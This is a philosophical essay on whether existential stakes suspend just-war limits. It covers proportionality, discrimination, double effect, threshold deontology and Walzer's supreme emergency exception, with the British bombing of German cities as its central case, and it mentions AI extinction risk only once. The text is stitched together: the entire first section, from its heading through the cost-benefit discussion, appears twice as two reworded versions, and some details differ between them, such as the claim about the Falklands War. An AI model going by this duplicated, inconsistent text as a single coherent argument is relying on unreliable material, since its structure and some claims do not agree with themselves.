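# Do Existential Stakes Suspend Proportionality? Just-War Limits, Nuclear Weapons and AI Risk

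## Discrimination, proportionality and cost-benefit analysis

Just war theory is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with when a state may go to war and what it may do while fighting. It stands between pacifism, which rejects all war, and realism, which denies that morality applies to war. Philosophers divide the theory into *jus ad bellum*, which covers the decision to go to war, and *jus in bello*, which covers conduct during war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists six usual conditions for the decision to go to war: a just cause, legitimate authority, right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality and last resort. It lists discrimination, proportionality and necessity as the conditions for conduct.

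A government is under most pressure to abandon the conditions that protect civilians and limit destruction when it believes that everything is at stake. It may fear the end of its political community or the end of humanity. A conqueror can absorb a country and abolish its institutions while leaving most of its people alive. Such a conquest is not normally an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. Some writers have concluded that the usual limits can be set aside when a nation or the species might perish. Whether they are right depends on what the limits are and what setting them aside means.

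### The rules

In *Deterrence and Deontology*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (1985) states the two rules that matter most here. Discrimination requires armed forces to respect the difference between combatants and noncombatants; in particular, "the intentional killing of noncombatants is forbidden". Proportionality requires that the good an act aims at outweigh the bad consequences it might cause, "when probabilities are taken into account".

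Much of the later argument depends on the phrase about probabilities. Nobody who orders an attack knows exactly what will follow. People usually allow for this uncertainty by using expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 100 expected deaths.

McMahan thought both rules plausible but somewhat indeterminate. Proportionality requires comparisons that nobody can make precisely, such as weighing one group's lives against another's liberty and independence. Discrimination depends on what an attacker intends, and philosophers have no agreed test for intention.

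Necessity requires that no less harmful means would achieve the same good. If knocking out an attacker would save my life, killing him is unnecessary, even though it would be proportionate. When applied to starting a war, this requirement is called last resort. In *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, McMahan (2016) distinguishes proportionality, which compares the harm an act causes with the harm it prevents, from necessity, which compares the act with other ways of achieving the same defensive aim. A war can therefore be proportionate but unnecessary, if it does less harm than it prevents but diplomacy would have prevented the same harm while doing less. It can also be necessary but disproportionate, if it is the only way to achieve a good that is too small to justify it.

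Proportionality applies both to a war as a whole and to each attack within it. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, Thomas Hurka (2005) illustrates the first with the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. The invasion gave NATO a just cause, yet most people think a military defence of the country would have been horribly wrong because it risked a global nuclear war. In his example of a single attack, an air force may bomb a vital arms factory even though a few civilians nearby will unavoidably die, but it may not kill thousands of civilians for a trivial military gain. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) similarly treats an attack as indiscriminate if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

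The two judgments use different baselines. A leader deciding on war compares it with not fighting, while an officer deciding on an air raid compares it only with not carrying out that raid. They are still connected, at least morally. Hurka argues that military advantage has no value of its own, so the amount of side-effect harm it can justify depends on what the war is for. Forces fighting a genocidal enemy such as Nazi Germany may cause more such harm than Britain could have in the Falklands. The Protocol makes no such allowance, and its rules bind both sides equally whatever their causes. But if Hurka is right about the morality, the ordinary rule already permits more destruction when the stakes are greater, without any need for an exception.

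### Intended and foreseen harm

Discrimination does not forbid every act that kills civilians. The traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard illustration. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while a tactical bomber hits a military target knowing that nearby civilians will die. Under the doctrine, even if both are certain to kill the same number of civilians, the terror bomber acts impermissibly and the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly.

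The traditional Catholic formulation of double effect sets four conditions: the act must be good or at least morally neutral in itself, the agent must not will the bad effect, the good effect must not come about by means of the bad one, and the good must be large enough to compensate for the harm. People often forget the last condition, which is a proportionality requirement. Even if civilian deaths are "collateral", meaning that the attacker did not aim at them, there may still be too many. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer added that soldiers must accept some extra risk, or give up some advantage, to reduce such deaths.

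The line between means and side effect is hard to draw when the stakes are highest. McMahan considered the use of battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe, where large numbers of civilians would be living near the fighting. A British church study of 1982 held that anyone who chose to fight with such a weapon was aiming at the civilians' deaths. Others replied that the deaths were unintended, because the armies would have achieved their purpose just as well had no civilians been there. On that view, discrimination does not rule the weapons out, and proportionality is the only restraint left. If proportionality lapsed in an emergency, those civilians would have very little protection.

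### How proportionality differs from cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis compares policies by their expected gains and losses on a common scale, usually money. Proportionality can look like the same exercise, and some just-war writers have come close to treating it that way. James Turner Johnson, for instance, held that the total good a war causes must outweigh the total evil.

Hurka thinks that not every benefit of a war counts toward its proportionality. Suppose a country with a just cause for war is in a recession, and the war would lift the world economy, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. He denies that this gain can make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate. The same goes for faster scientific research, or the satisfaction of soldiers tired of training. In his view, the relevant goods are those contained in the war's just causes. Some causes,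 such as resisting aggression, are sufficient to justify fighting. Others, such as disarming the aggressor and deterring future aggressors, count only once a sufficient cause exists. Deterrence may have done more to make the Falklands War proportionate than the recovery of a few thinly populated islands did.

He finds no similar restriction on which harms count. If a war causes an economic slump, that counts against it, even though an economic boom would not count in its favor. A cost-benefit analyst would count both.

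Whether a benefit counts towards proportionality can depend on how the war produces it, as well as on the type of good. In *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), Hurka imagines that in 1990 Iraq had seized Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait and driven up the price of oil. Preventing the resulting damage to the world economy would have been a relevant benefit of war, because it would have followed from ending the aggression. Ending a recession through military spending is not a relevant benefit, because it comes only from the means of fighting. Hurka also limits the alternatives with which a war is compared. The money spent on the 1991 Gulf War might have done more good as development aid to Africa, which for a consequentialist makes the war wrong. Hurka disagrees, because aid was not a way of getting Iraq out of Kuwait. Oberman (2017) challenges this restriction in *War and poverty*. Just-war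 theorists usually count only the death and destruction a war causes, but he argues that they should sometimes also count the poverty left unrelieved.

Other philosophers doubt that benefits should be excluded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war argues that economic progress also saves lives, so a complete ban on counting it would need a very strong ranking of some values over others. McMahan (2014), in *Proportionality and Just Cause*, rejects an argument for the exclusion that he made ten years earlier, which was that goods unable to justify a war could not help to justify one. He now argues that goods outside the just cause cannot justify extra harm to people who have made themselves liable to it, typically by their responsibility for a wrongful threat, but may sometimes offset harm to people who are not liable. It seems odd to count the income that some civilians lose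 through military action but not the economic benefits it brings to civilians.

I would not rest the contrast with cost-benefit analysis on excluded benefits alone, then.

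## Discrimination, proportionality and cost-benefit analysis

Just war theory is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with when a state may go to war and what it may do while fighting. It stands between pacifism, the view that all war is wrong, and realism, the view that morality does not apply to war. It has two parts, *jus ad bellum*, which covers the decision to go to war, and *jus in bello*, which covers conduct during it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists six usual conditions for going to war: a just cause, legitimate authority, right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality and last resort. For conduct, it lists discrimination, proportionality and necessity.

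The conditions that protect civilians and limit destruction come under most pressure when a government believes that the survival of its country or of humanity is at stake. A conqueror who absorbs a country and abolishes its institutions ends a political community but may leave most of its members alive. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future value, so the conquest of a single country does not normally amount to one. Some writers have concluded that the usual limits give way when a nation or the species might perish. Whether they are right depends on what the limits are and on what "give way" means.

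### The rules

In *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985), the philosopher Jeff McMahan states the two rules that matter most here. Discrimination requires armed forces to respect the difference between combatants and noncombatants and, in particular, "the intentional killing of noncombatants is forbidden". Proportionality requires that the good an act aims at outweigh the bad consequences it might cause, "when probabilities are taken into account".

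Much of the later argument depends on the phrase about probabilities. Nobody who orders an attack knows exactly what will follow. The usual way to allow for this is to use expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 100 expected deaths.

McMahan thought the rules of proportionality and discrimination were plausible but somewhat indeterminate. Proportionality requires comparisons that nobody can make precisely, such as weighing the lives of one group against the liberty and independence of another. Discrimination depends on what an attacker intends, and philosophers have no agreed test for intention.

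Necessity requires that no less harmful means would achieve the same good. If the victim of a life-threatening attack can stop the attacker by knocking him out, killing him would be proportionate but unnecessary. When applied to starting a war, this requirement is called last resort. According to *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello* (McMahan, 2016), proportionality compares the harm an act causes with the harm it prevents, while necessity compares the act with other ways of achieving the same defensive aim. A war can therefore pass one test and fail the other. It may prevent more harm than it causes even though diplomacy would have prevented the same harm while causing less, or it may be the only way to achieve a good that is too small to justify the war.

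Proportionality applies to a war as a whole and to each attack within it. Thomas Hurka (2005), in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, illustrates the judgment about a whole war with the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. The invasion gave NATO a just cause, yet most people think a military defence of the country would have been horribly wrong because it risked a global nuclear war. In his example of a single attack, an air force may bomb a vital arms factory even though a few civilians nearby will unavoidably die, but it may not kill thousands of civilians for a trivial military gain. Article 51 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets a legal rule for attacks, treating one as indiscriminate if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

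The two judgments use different baselines. A leader deciding on war compares it with not fighting, while an officer deciding on an air raid compares it only with not carrying out that raid. The judgments are still connected, at least morally. Hurka argues that military advantage has no value of its own, so the amount of side-effect harm it can justify depends on what the war is for. On his view, forces fighting a genocidal enemy such as Nazi Germany may cause more of this harm than Britain was permitted to cause in the Falklands. The Protocol makes no such allowance, and its rules bind both sides equally whatever their causes. But if Hurka is right about the morality, the ordinary rule already permits more destruction when the stakes are greater, without any exception.

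### Intended and foreseen harm

Discrimination does not forbid every act that kills civilians. The traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard example of a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's will, and a tactical bomber, who hits a military target knowing that nearby civilians will die. Under the doctrine, the terror bombing is wrong and the tactical bombing can be permissible, even if both are certain to kill the same number of civilians.

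The traditional Catholic formulation of double effect sets four conditions: the act must be good or at least indifferent in itself; the agent must not will the bad effect; the bad effect must not be the means to the good one; and the good must be large enough to compensate for the harm. People often forget the last, which is a proportionality condition. Calling civilian deaths "collateral" denies that the attacker aimed at them but doesn't settle whether there were too many. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer added that those who cause such deaths must accept some extra risk to themselves, or give up some advantage, to keep the number down.

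The line between means and side effect can be hard to draw when the stakes are very high. McMahan considered the use of battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe, where many civilians would be near the fighting. A 1982 British church study held that anyone who chose to fight with such a weapon was aiming at the civilians' deaths. Others would reply that the deaths were unintended, because the armies would have achieved their purpose just as well if no civilians had been there. On that view, discrimination does not rule out the weapons, and proportionality has to provide most of the restraint. If proportionality lapsed in an emergency, those civilians would then have very little protection.

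### How proportionality differs from cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis compares policies by their expected gains and losses on a common scale, usually money. Proportionality can look like the same exercise, and some just-war writers have come close to treating it that way. James Turner Johnson, for instance, held that the total good a war causes must outweigh the total evil.

Hurka thinks only some of the goods a war produces count toward its proportionality. Suppose a country has a just cause for war and is also in a recession, and the war would lift the world economy as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. Hurka denies that this gain can make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate. He says the same of faster scientific research and the satisfaction of soldiers tired of training. In his view, the relevant goods are those contained in the war's just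 causes. Some causes, such as resisting aggression, are sufficient to justify fighting. Others, such as disarming the aggressor and deterring future aggressors, contribute only once a sufficient cause exists. The Falklands War, for example, may have been disproportionate in itself and become proportionate only through its effect on international security.

He finds no similar restriction on harms, so an economic slump counts against a war even though an economic boom does not count in its favor. A cost-benefit analyst would count both.

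Whether a benefit counts towards proportionality can depend on how the war produces it, as well as on the type of good. In *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), Hurka imagines that in 1990 Iraq had seized Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait and driven up the price of oil. Preventing the resulting damage to the world economy would have counted in favour of war, because it would have followed from ending the aggression itself. Ending a recession through military spending does not count, because that benefit comes only from the means of fighting. Hurka also limits the alternatives with which a war must be compared. The money spent on the 1991 Gulf War might have done more good as development aid to Africa. For a consequentialist that would make the war wrong, but for Hurka it does not, because aid was not a way of getting Iraq out of Kuwait. In *War and poverty*, Oberman (2017) disagrees. Just-war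 theorists usually count only the death and destruction a war causes, and he argues that they should sometimes also count the poverty it leaves unrelieved.

Other philosophers doubt that the theory should exclude such benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war objects that economic progress also saves lives, so a complete ban on counting it would need a very strong ranking of some values over others. McMahan (2014), in *Proportionality and Just Cause*, rejects his own argument for the exclusion from ten years earlier, which was that goods unable to justify a war could not help to justify one. He now argues that goods outside the just cause cannot justify extra harm to people who are liable to harm because they bear responsibility for a wrongful threat, but may sometimes offset harm to bystanders, who are not liable. It seems odd, for example, to count the income that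 some civilians lose through military action but not the economic benefits it brings to civilians.

So the exclusion of benefits is a weak basis for the whole contrast with cost-benefit analysis. A firmer difference is how harms are weighted. McMahan holds that an act that harms people who are not liable must prevent substantially more harm than it causes. The firmest difference is that proportionality applies alongside discrimination. Under the law as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets it out, attackers must choose a lawful target, and even then the incidental harm to civilians must not be excessive. In a plain cost-benefit comparison, a large enough gain can outweigh the deliberate killing of civilians, but under the just-war rules a favourable balance does not make them lawful targets.

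### Three claims about high stakes

People who say that existential stakes change the rules may be making any of three claims, and they often run them together:

- High stakes switch proportionality off.
- High stakes lift discrimination and leave proportionality in force.
- High stakes are simply a large entry in the proportionality comparison.

To suspend a rule is to hold that it does not apply, which is a much stronger position than holding that it applies and that one side of the comparison is enormous. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, trace Walzer's remark that nuclear weapons "explode the theory of just war" to the weapons' effect on discrimination. The weapons upset an idea of war in which telling soldiers from civilians at least made sense. Although the remark sounds like a suspension, it is about a kind of weapon and gives no reason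 to think that a sufficiently grave danger releases a government from comparing harm with good.

It is also odd to argue from the size of the danger that proportionality is suspended. Anyone who says a measure is permissible because so many lives depend on it is already weighing those lives against the harm the measure will do. A defender of suspension could reply that the weighing happens once, to establish the emergency, and then stops. But then no response to the emergency could be excessive, even one likely to kill more people than the danger itself.

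Suspending the requirement of discrimination is a more modest proposal. Walzer's exception for a "supreme emergency", an imminent and extraordinary danger, is one version. Another is threshold deontology, the view that a moral prohibition holds until obeying it would result in more than a set amount of harm. McMahan accepts that even the constraint against intentionally harming innocent people can yield when respecting it would have substantially worse consequences. He adds that the harm prevented must commonly be greater when the victims' deaths are a means than when they are a side effect. On this view, the comparison of harms becomes more demanding when the prohibition is lifted.

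Giving high stakes heavy weight in a proportionality assessment requires no exception to proportionality, and the stakes can count for or against fighting. In the case of Czechoslovakia, they counted against it. McMahan, in *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*, applies the same reasoning to a country defending itself. He argues that Ukraine must attend closely to the risk of nuclear escalation, which may make it impermissible for Ukraine to achieve all of its just goals.

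Official language can leave it unclear which claim is being made. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict. *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases* recounts that the Court could not decide whether their use would be lawful in extreme self-defence, in which "the very survival of a State would be at stake". Seven of the fourteen judges approved that advice, and the president cast the deciding vote. A lawyer could read the gap in any of the three ways. The gap also concerns the survival of a state, not of humanity.

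In a hypothetical case, a government is considering a strike on an enemy's weapons. The strike has a 50% chance of saving 2 million people, so its expected benefit is 1 million lives. It also adds a 1% risk of a war that would kill 100 million, so its expected harm is also 1 million lives. If the added risk were 2%, the expected harm would be 2 million lives, and the strike would fail a test that compares expected harm with expected benefit. It would fail McMahan's stricter standard for harm to innocent people even at 1%, because it would not prevent substantially more harm than it caused.

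Raising the stakes can change the result in either direction, but the same rule still applies. If the strike had a 50% chance of saving 200 million people, its expected benefit would be 100 million lives, and a 2% risk of the same war would no longer outweigh it. If instead the resulting war would kill 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive, the original strike would break even at an added risk of one in 8,000.

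The other two rules also still apply. If the original strike added a 0.5% risk of the war, its expected benefit would be 1 million lives and its expected harm 500,000. If a blockade had a 45% chance of saving the same 2 million people and added only a 0.1% risk of the war, its expected benefit would be 900,000 lives and its expected harm 100,000. The strike would then be proportionate on a simple count but unnecessary, because the blockade would save a net 800,000 expected lives and the strike only 500,000.

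If there were no blockade, and the strike worked by deliberately killing 10,000 civilians to frighten the enemy government into giving up its weapons, it would still save 490,000 more lives than it took on a simple count, but discrimination would forbid it. Someone who thinks the stakes suspend discrimination might allow the strike, but proportionality would require them to reject it if the risk of war rose to 2%. Someone who thinks the stakes suspend proportionality would have no proportionality objection at 2%, or even at 20%, where the strike would take 20 million expected lives to save 1 million.

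These questions became urgent in the early 1980s because nuclear deterrence relied on threats of retaliation that many moralists thought it would be wrong to carry out. Churches and philosophers took up the problem together. In a 1983 pastoral letter, the American Catholic bishops found that planned uses of nuclear weapons would violate proportionality, but they still gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". Others argued over whether the intention to retaliate was itself wrong. These questions have returned with AI, which researchers and the heads of some AI companies have warned could cause human extinction. Some people have concluded that a danger of that size calls for more than the ordinary weighing of harms and benefits.

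## When national survival is said to permit attacks on civilians

The best-known case for suspending the principle of discrimination to save a nation comes from Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*. He took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill, who had applied it to Britain's situation in 1939. Walzer thought the phrase was partly rhetoric, meant to wear down resistance to measures that the rules of war forbid. But he also thought it contained an argument that some dangers go beyond the ordinary fearfulness of war and may require those measures.

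Walzer set this argument against two rivals. An absolutist holds that the rules bind whatever the consequences. Defenders of a "sliding scale" hold that the more just an army's cause, the more rules it may break. Walzer rejected the sliding scale because soldiers usually believe in their cause, so they would gradually erode civilians' rights. Hurka's claim that a better cause justifies more side-effect harm is different, because it keeps the ban on aiming at civilians. Walzer's own maxim was to do justice unless the heavens "are (really) about to fall", which means that the rules bind both sides in full until then.

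### The two tests

Walzer insisted that a supreme emergency requires a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind.

In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, said that a man about to be killed will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer, who called this the back-to-the-wall argument, replied that people do not always strike at the innocent to save themselves, and that they often have a duty to accept the risk of death. A government with its back to the wall may face anything from a small loss of territory to the murder of millions, and only the worst of these outcomes could justify killing civilians.

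Walzer used Nazism as his standard for the worst kind of threat. A German victory threatened most of Europe, so he asked whether a threat to one nation alone would be enough to justify attacking civilians. He was inclined to say yes, "though not without hesitation and worry". An individual may fight off an attacker but may not kill bystanders to save himself, and it is unclear why a nation should be allowed to do more. Walzer considered whether killing a few to save many could justify it, but rejected this because large nations would then have wider permissions than small ones. He settled on the view that people can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where entire peoples are enslaved or massacred is unbearable.

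### The bombing of German cities

Walzer's example is the British air campaign against German cities, which by his figures killed some 300,000 people, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. In June 1940 British orders still forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, the air force told its crews to aim at the middle of a city. By early 1942 their orders were to aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories. That year Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated that raids on working-class housing could leave a third of the German population homeless by 1943.

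The doctrine of double effect could not justify the British bombing. A 1941 study found that only about two-thirds of the bombers sent out attacked their target, and only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of it, or about two in nine of all the bombers sent. Walzer remarked that the British could foresee, without intending it, that the factory would survive.

He defended the decision to bomb cities for the period when Germany seemed likely to win and Britain had no other way of striking it. He asked readers to suppose that, without the raids, the probability of eventually defeating Germany would have fallen sharply, though he declined to put numbers on this. He thought leaders in that position had to "wager" a definite crime against an immeasurable evil, and that the more certain a German victory looked, the stronger their justification was.

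In his view the justification had run out by the summer of 1942. Churchill said that July that Russian resistance and American entry into the war had opened up other ways of winning. The raids continued until the spring of 1945, and most of the German civilians they killed died after the emergency had passed. Bass (2020) reports in *Just and Unjust Proliferation* that John Rawls, who also accepted the exception, thought it ended in the autumn of 1941, or perhaps as late as Stalingrad in 1943. Even with hindsight, two philosophers who accepted the same principle disagreed about when the attacks on civilians should have stopped.

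Supporters of the later raids argued that the bombing would shorten the war and save lives overall. Walzer thought this would not justify the raids even if it was true, because his exception requires a particular kind of catastrophe.

The catastrophe must also be one that someone else threatens. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, defended the atomic bombing of Hiroshima as the way to avoid a far larger slaughter. Walzer replied that the Americans were themselves threatening that slaughter. They were already burning Japanese cities, and they would need to invade only because they insisted on unconditional surrender when they could have asked for less.

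Walzer held that the deliberate killing of civilians was murder even between 1940 and 1942. He argued that the victims' rights are "still standing at the very moment they are overridden", and that the leaders who override them do what they must and are guilty of it. He called this the problem of dirty hands. He wanted the wrong acknowledged, but did not want the leaders prosecuted. After the war the British government gave no peerage to Arthur Harris, who had commanded the bombers, and Westminster Abbey had a plaque for the dead pilots of Fighter Command but none for the bomber crews. Walzer thought this was a cruel and evasive way to acknowledge the wrong, and that Churchill should have told the country plainly what wrong had been done for its survival.

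Many readers find it contradictory to say that leaders ought to do something wrong. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, thinks Walzer could have avoided the paradox by saying that when two serious duties conflict, a person should follow the weightier one. Regret is still appropriate because the other duty counted for something. This account is tidier, but it gives up some of what Walzer wanted, since regret is much milder than guilt for murder.

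### Which rule gives way

Readers of Walzer disagree about which rules a supreme emergency suspends. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, takes him to mean that a state may ignore both discrimination and proportionality. Colaner, in *How Just War Theory May Survive Without the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, takes him to mean that a state may ignore discrimination but must still observe proportionality. Colaner wrongly says that Walzer approved of the bombing of Dresden, which Walzer condemned, but is right that proportionality still applies. Walzer wrote that in these very special cases the only remaining restraints are "those of usefulness and proportionality".

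However, he made it hard for proportionality to limit attacks on civilians. He wrote that the consequences of a Nazi victory were "literally beyond calculation" and that necessity "knows no rules". If the harm to be prevented cannot be measured, no number of civilian deaths can exceed it.

Suppose a government can choose between two bombing plans. One would kill 50,000 civilians and cut the chance of defeat by 10 percentage points. The other would kill 500,000 and cut it by 11 points. If defeat would mean 20 million deaths, the larger plan would save 200,000 more lives in expectation than the smaller one but kill 450,000 more civilians. Proportionality therefore rules out the larger plan and may allow the smaller one. If defeat is immeasurably bad, the extra point justifies any number of civilian deaths, and the government should choose the larger plan. Coleman's reading misstates Walzer,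 but it describes fairly well what would happen if leaders took "immeasurable" literally. Proportionality can limit attacks in an emergency only if leaders treat the danger as very large but finite.

### Threshold deontology

Walzer's exception is a case of threshold deontology. Primoratz quotes Frederik Kaufman's description of it as a threshold view "just shy of absolutism".

The rule sets a threshold for the expected harm that a forbidden act would prevent. Below the threshold, the prohibition holds even if the act would save many more people than it killed. Once the threshold is reached, the prohibition no longer rules out the act, but the act must still be necessary and proportionate. An absolutist in effect sets the threshold at infinity. A consequentialist uses no threshold and compares the harm prevented with the harm done.

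Suppose T is 1 million deaths, an enemy victory would kill 10 million people, and a government could make that victory less likely by deliberately killing 10,000 civilians. If the attack lowered the probability of defeat by 5 percentage points, H would be 500,000. The attack would save 50 people on average for each one it killed, but it would still be forbidden because H is below T. If it lowered the probability by 20 points, H would be 2 million and the prohibition would no longer apply.

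Critics of such views object that any value of T looks arbitrary, since nobody can say why it should be 1 million and not 900,000 or 3 million. They also object that a tiny change near the threshold reverses the verdict. In the example, an attack that lowered the probability of defeat by 9.9 points would be murder and one that lowered it by 10.1 points would be permissible, though no intelligence service could tell the two cases apart.

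Defenders can reply that people use many concepts without exact boundaries. No precise number of hairs makes a man bald, yet some men are clearly bald. Similarly, killing 10,000 civilians to save 10,001 people would be wrong, while most people would think killing them to save a continent was justified. Uncertainty about the cases in between doesn't make these two uncertain. An absolutist avoids having to draw a line, but must accept that no catastrophe, however large, could justify killing civilians.

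The reversal near T is also less strange than it looks, because any method that ends in a yes or a no has a point at which the answer changes. Under cost-benefit analysis, for example, a dam gets built if it is worth slightly more than it costs but not if it is worth slightly less. If the prohibition has great but limited weight, the reasons on each side are nearly equal around T, so a mistake there is small by the theory's own measure.

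That reply conflicts with Walzer's claim that civilians' rights do not diminish as the danger grows. If the prohibition is a heavy consideration weighed against lives, the threshold theorist is always weighing lives and differs from the consequentialist only in how much weight the prohibition gets. Walzer can make the reversal less sharp in another way, because he thinks the killing is murder on either side of the threshold. Past the threshold, leaders must commit the murder, but they are still guilty of it.

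A more practical answer is to treat doubtful cases as forbidden. If T is between 500,000 and 3 million deaths, a government should not attack unless it can show that H exceeds 3 million. The threshold remains vague, but leaders cannot use that vagueness to justify an attack.

Leaders might also exploit the threshold by making the danger worse. In the example, a government with an H of 990,000 could reach the threshold by cancelling an evacuation that would have saved enough of its own people. It would be absurd if abandoning them gave it permission to kill foreigners. H can sensibly be fixed by excluding any harm that the government could have prevented by permissible means. Walzer used the same idea in his reply to Stimson.

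Finally, a threshold need not be a number of deaths. Walzer's is the destruction of a people, which is why he could give small nations the same permission as large ones. But a nation of 500,000 might be able to escape extermination only by killing 3 million enemy civilians. This danger would meet Walzer's threshold, so the prohibition on attacking civilians would no longer apply. Only proportionality could still rule out the attack, and whether it did would depend on how much a community's survival counts against the lives of six times as many people, which Walzer never specified.

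### How grave the danger must be

Primoratz finds four different dangers in Walzer's writings on supreme emergency. In descending order of severity, they are a threat to morality itself, an age of barbarism across a continent, the extermination or enslavement of one nation, and a threat to the "survival and freedom" of a political community. The last could include a conquest that ends a country's independence but leaves most of its people alive.

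Primoratz doesn't think the loss of independence could justify mass killing. He also finds the idea of a threat to morality itself unintelligible, because prisoners and guards went on making moral judgments even in the Nazi and Soviet camps. He excludes enslavement because enslaved people can hope for freedom, while extermination is final. His "moral disaster" view covers only the extermination of a people and the ethnic cleansing of a whole people from its land. Including ethnic cleansing fits awkwardly with his reasoning, because people who have been driven out can hope to return. His list is still much shorter than Walzer's. He accepts that Britain in 1940 may fall outside it, and he regards the bombing of German cities as an atrocity that was unjustified at every stage.

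Stephen Nathanson, whose criticism Primoratz discusses, would abolish the exception. He argues that people facing almost any urgent threat will see it as a supreme emergency. After September 11, 2001, many Americans believed that their civilization was in danger, and Osama bin Laden's supporters probably believed the same of theirs. If both could claim the exception, civilians would be safer under an absolute ban.

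Primoratz answers that people can misapply any moral rule. He imagines telling a people facing extermination that they must accept their fate, even though attacking enemy civilians is their only chance, because others might later abuse the precedent. That would be a poor reason to give them, but a much better one to give someone drafting a treaty or a military manual, who has to consider everyone who will one day claim to be in an emergency. Nathanson's argument therefore seems stronger as a case for keeping the exception out of the law than for the claim that no desperate people could ever be justified in attacking civilians.

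C.A.J. Coady also questions who may claim the exception. Walzer wrote as if only states could, but some insurgents also speak for a political community, and Coady asks why large corporations or individuals in desperate danger should be left out. The exception is credible only because it is rare, so each new claimant makes it less credible. Coady concludes that nobody should have it. Primoratz prefers to grant it to peoples, which includes some stateless groups but excludes corporations.

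### Whether killing civilians was the only way

Even when a danger is grave and imminent, killing civilians may not avert it. Walzer accepted that leaders could never be sure it would, and would have to gamble after taking the best advice available. Primoratz thinks this gives too little weight to the civilians whose lives are being gambled. He adds a third condition, that leaders must have very strong reasons to believe that the attack will work and that nothing else will. Without such reasons, they must not attack, even if they face disaster.

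Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, argues that Britain could not have met such a condition. He says the air force itself had largely created the choice between bombing cities and doing nothing. Its leaders had favoured attacks on civilian morale since 1918, and Hugh Trenchard, who dominated it between the wars, built it for that purpose. In the early 1930s another officer, John Slessor, proposed supporting the army by bombing supply lines, communications and headquarters. If the air force had followed Slessor, the government would have had other options in 1940. Britain was also not really alone, as Terry Nardin had pointed out too, since it had considerable help from the Commonwealth.

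Bellamy adds that the bombing did not work. German production in July 1944 was more than three times its level in February 1942, though we can't know from that figure what production would have been without the raids. He also argues that bombs dropped on houses do nothing to stop an invading army, and that a country close to defeat has no bombs to spare. He finds it hard to think of a war that anyone won by killing civilians.

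This damages Walzer's example more than his principle. A philosopher can always imagine a case in which the attack would work, and Walzer did present Britain's choice partly as a thought experiment. But an exception with no clear historical instance offers little help to a government deciding what to do.

Bellamy's proposal reverses Walzer's. He keeps the ban on aiming at civilians absolute but counts more unintended civilian harm as proportionate when the stakes are higher. In a supreme emergency, pilots could fly higher to avoid anti-aircraft fire even though their bombs would then hit more civilians. Soldiers in doubt could assume that the people in front of them were combatants. Bellamy would allow "almost any degree of collateral damage" if the military target mattered enough, and he thinks small nuclear weapons might even be permissible against concentrations of troops.

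This requires no exception to either rule, only more weight on one side of the proportionality comparison. Yet "almost any degree" is close to no limit at all. On Bellamy's view, an army might be allowed to kill 200,000 civilians as a side effect of destroying a vital headquarters, but forbidden to kill 5,000 on purpose even if that would achieve as much. He thinks fewer civilians would probably die under his rule than under Walzer's, but admits he cannot prove it. He also expects a ban without exceptions to be easier to defend against terrorists and others who want to weaken it.

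### Permission, excuse or breakdown

Brian Orend accepts that nations in a supreme emergency will kill civilians, but he denies that the killing is ever justified. He sees such an emergency as a moral tragedy in which every option is wrong, though extreme duress can excuse the one a nation takes. He compares the nation to a man who grabs a bystander as a shield against a murderer. The man does wrong, but people may excuse him if he acted out of terror.

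Primoratz replies that governments decide to bomb cities in committees, with papers to consult and time to compare alternatives, rather than in terror. The reply is convincing because the British campaign lasted for years. People also offer excuses after the fact, so knowing that it might later be forgiven does not help a cabinet decide whether to order a raid.

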